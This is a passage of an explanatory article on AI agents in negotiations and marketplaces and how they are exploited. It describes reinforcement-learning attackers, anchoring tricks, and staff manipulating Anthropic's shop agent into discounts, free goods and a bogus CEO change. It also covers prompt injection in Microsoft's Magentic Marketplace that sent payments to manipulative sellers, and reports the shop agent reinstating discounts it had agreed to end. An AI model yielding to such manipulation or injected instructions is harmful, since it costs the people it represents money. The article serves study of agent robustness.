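credit for a move = own advantage + β × γ × (opponent's advantage) × (discounted sum of own past advantages)

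Here β sets the weight of the second term, and γ makes older rounds count for less. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and a generous offer loses the agent 0.5 but gains its opponent 1. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was +1, the credit is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.31, so training makes the offer more likely. If it was −1, the credit is −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31, so training makes the offer less likely. The agent learns to help opponents when earlier rounds have gone well for it and to withhold help when they have gone badly, which is close to tit-for-tat. Training requires both players' results, but the trained agent sees only what an ordinary player would see.

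The team also had the agent play half its training games against past versions of itself. Without these games, the agents that divided hats, books and balls became greedy. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The considerate agents had trained to maximise the two players' combined score.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
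| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Considerate | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from cooperation but lost little to greedy opponents. They also took some advantage of considerate agents, earning 44.9 to the others' 37.1. Six of the eight training runs produced cooperative agents and two produced greedy ones, which partly explains why their average score with copies is below 50.

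The team then froze these agents and trained new attackers against them, using the learning method that had exploited GPT-OSS-120B. The attackers learned to cooperate because that was the best response they could find. This failed attack is more informative than most because the method had already worked on GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano. However, the comparison favours the new agents, since they had practised the game and the other two models had not.

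Each attacker trained for about 12 hours on one graphics processor, far less than the attackers that beat KataGo, so a longer or different attack might find more. Training also gave the attackers little reward for exploiting the last round, because asking for all the coins then adds only 2.5 points on average to a ten-round total of about 500 against a fully considerate partner.

All the games had two players, so the team didn't test what two attackers could do together. The method worked only with Qwen-2.5 models. When the team tried it on Olmo, another open model, without retuning, all three runs broke down and produced garbled text. Because the agents played the games they had trained on, the results don't show whether they would be as careful in an ordinary negotiation.

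### Bargaining over a price

Persuasion matters more in real negotiations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to haggle as the buyer of products listed on Amazon. In each negotiation, the buyer's budget and the seller's cost were secret. The buyer scored 1 for paying only the seller's cost, 0 for paying its whole budget or making no deal, and −1 for offering more than its budget.

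The untrained buyer tended to open close to its limit. With a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70, it offered $50 and then jumped to $56. After training, it opened at $10, moved up to $25 and bought the product for $30.

The researchers tested the buyers on 128 new products, negotiating four times for each. They also instructed the seller to plead desperately, insult and threaten the buyer, or refuse nearly every offer. The table gives average scores for the trained buyer, the same model before training, and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort.

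| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 | Untrained buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.16 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.37 |

Training made the buyer a much better bargainer, but the table does not show that it became less sensitive to pressure. Insults lowered the trained buyer's score by about 0.27 compared with a neutral seller, and GPT-5.4's by almost the same amount. Begging lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.02. Against the unyielding seller, GPT-5.4 did about as well as a buyer that walked away every time, so it neither gained nor was exploited. The untrained buyer did worse than if it had always walked away.

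The sellers were following instructions, and none had trained against the buyer they faced, so the trained buyer's own weaknesses are unknown. But its training amounts to an attack on the seller it practised against, a frozen copy of the same base model. The researchers' software blocked any sale below cost, but within that limit the buyer learned to take most of the available profit. It did less well against GPT-5.4 as the seller, scoring 0.41 and closing 75% of deals. GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91% against the same seller but scored only 0.18.

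The low opening offer may have worked because language models give too much weight to the first number they see. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate the purchase of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In 123 agreed sales of sedans, the final price closely followed the first price anyone proposed and was only weakly related to how much the buyer or seller cared about price.

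This is a correlation, and the team did not test an opponent who deliberately opened with an extreme price. But together with the buyer that learned to open at $10, it suggests that opening with an extreme price is an easy attack that requires no lying.

A ranked list of the buyer's preferences did not protect the seller. With the list, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 0 is its walk-away point and 1 its ideal deal, and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. With 100 negotiations per condition, the seller's change is small compared with the uncertainty, but the buyer's is clearer.

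The models understood the lists and correctly identified what the other side wanted in their written reasoning, but sellers used this mainly to accommodate buyers. When the two sides preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the deal matched the buyer's preference in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the car model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The researchers then required both agents to name something to ask for in exchange before each concession. This did not make the deals more efficient, and when both sides had the lists, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

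### When honest bidding is the best policy

A designer can sometimes choose the rules so that a simple policy is safe. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If an item is worth $90 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is $65, the bidder pays $65 whether it bids $75, $90 or $100. Bidding less than $90 risks losing an item it could have bought at a profit, and bidding more risks paying more than $90. Bidding the item's true value is therefore a best response to anything the rivals do.

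Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran this auction with language-model bidders whose values were $40, $65 and $90. The bidder with the highest value won all 30 trials with each of two models. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly $90 every time when it had that value. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from $75 to $100.

The less accurate bids cost nothing in these trials because the rivals bid so much less. A more determined rival could profit from such bids or use them to cause losses. If Llama 3.1 8B bid $75, a rival could win with $80, even though Llama would have gained $10 by winning at that price. If it bid $100, a rival who guessed this could bid $99 and make it lose $9. The auction guarantees that honest bidding is the best strategy, which protects only agents that bid honestly.

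Both models came from the same developer. The 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout are also consistent with a dishonest bid in as many as one auction in ten. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that checking only whether the right bidder won would have shown no difference between the models. A company that replaces the model behind its bidding agent would need to test the bids again.

### A shop run by Claude

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the company's model Claude ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. Staff could message it, and many tried to get it to misbehave. Anthropic reports that in the first phase they talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, which it let people apply to prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking costs.

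An employee pointed out to Claude, which was running the shop, that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better records of its costs and required it to check prices and delivery times before answering. It also added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, the number of free items halved, and weeks with losses largely disappeared.

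The chief executive was a weak safeguard. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. The improvement in the figures also overstates the gain in robustness, because the staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

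Employees then tried other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper believed this, mistook the vote on a name for an election, and announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. Anthropic later handed the shop to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who also found ways to get free goods.

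The project shows what motivated people could get from the agents over months, but it doesn't measure how often the agents fail. Anthropic had added no special defences against manipulation, and the customers knew unusually well how Claude worked. They were also playing for fun and had little to gain, whereas strangers who could resell the goods would have more reason to persist.

### Markets where agents meet agents

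*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses. Some of the service agents tried to manipulate the assistants with fake awards, claims of thousands of satisfied customers, warnings about food poisoning at rivals, and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the model in an ordinary message.

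The models differed greatly in how well they resisted manipulation. DIGIT reports that Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every attack. According to InfoQ (2025), strong prompt injection led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b to send all their payments to the manipulative seller. It also diverted some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's payments, although that model otherwise resisted well. The two smallest models gave in even to false authority and claims of popularity. All these models have newer successors, so their ranking matters less than the size of the gaps between them.

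Prompt injection counts as exploitation here, rather than as breaking into a system, because a seller in this market may send any text to a buyer's assistant, which makes a hidden instruction a legal move.

Sellers could also win business without manipulation or false claims, by being the first to reply. All the models strongly preferred the first proposal they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable as offering better quality. The assistants gave too much weight to the first proposal, like the buyers and sellers who settled near the first price in the car negotiations.

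A person whose agent bargains badly may never find out. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers in a week-long office marketplace for employees' belongings. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that, among 69 employees, sellers represented by Claude Opus 4.5 earned $2.68 more per item on average than those represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average deal value of about $22. Participants with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage. None of the agents had trained to exploit another, so an opponent trained to do so might do more damage.

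Personal agents now make purchases for their users, often from shops they will deal with only once. In those cases an agent can't use tit-for-tat, because it has no later round in which to respond to bad treatment. But the shop may meet thousands of copies of the same model and can keep trying opening moves until it finds one that works on all of them. Agents could get some of the protection of repeated play by sharing records of how shops have treated them, but Sarker and colleagues' results suggest that they would also need instructions for using those records.
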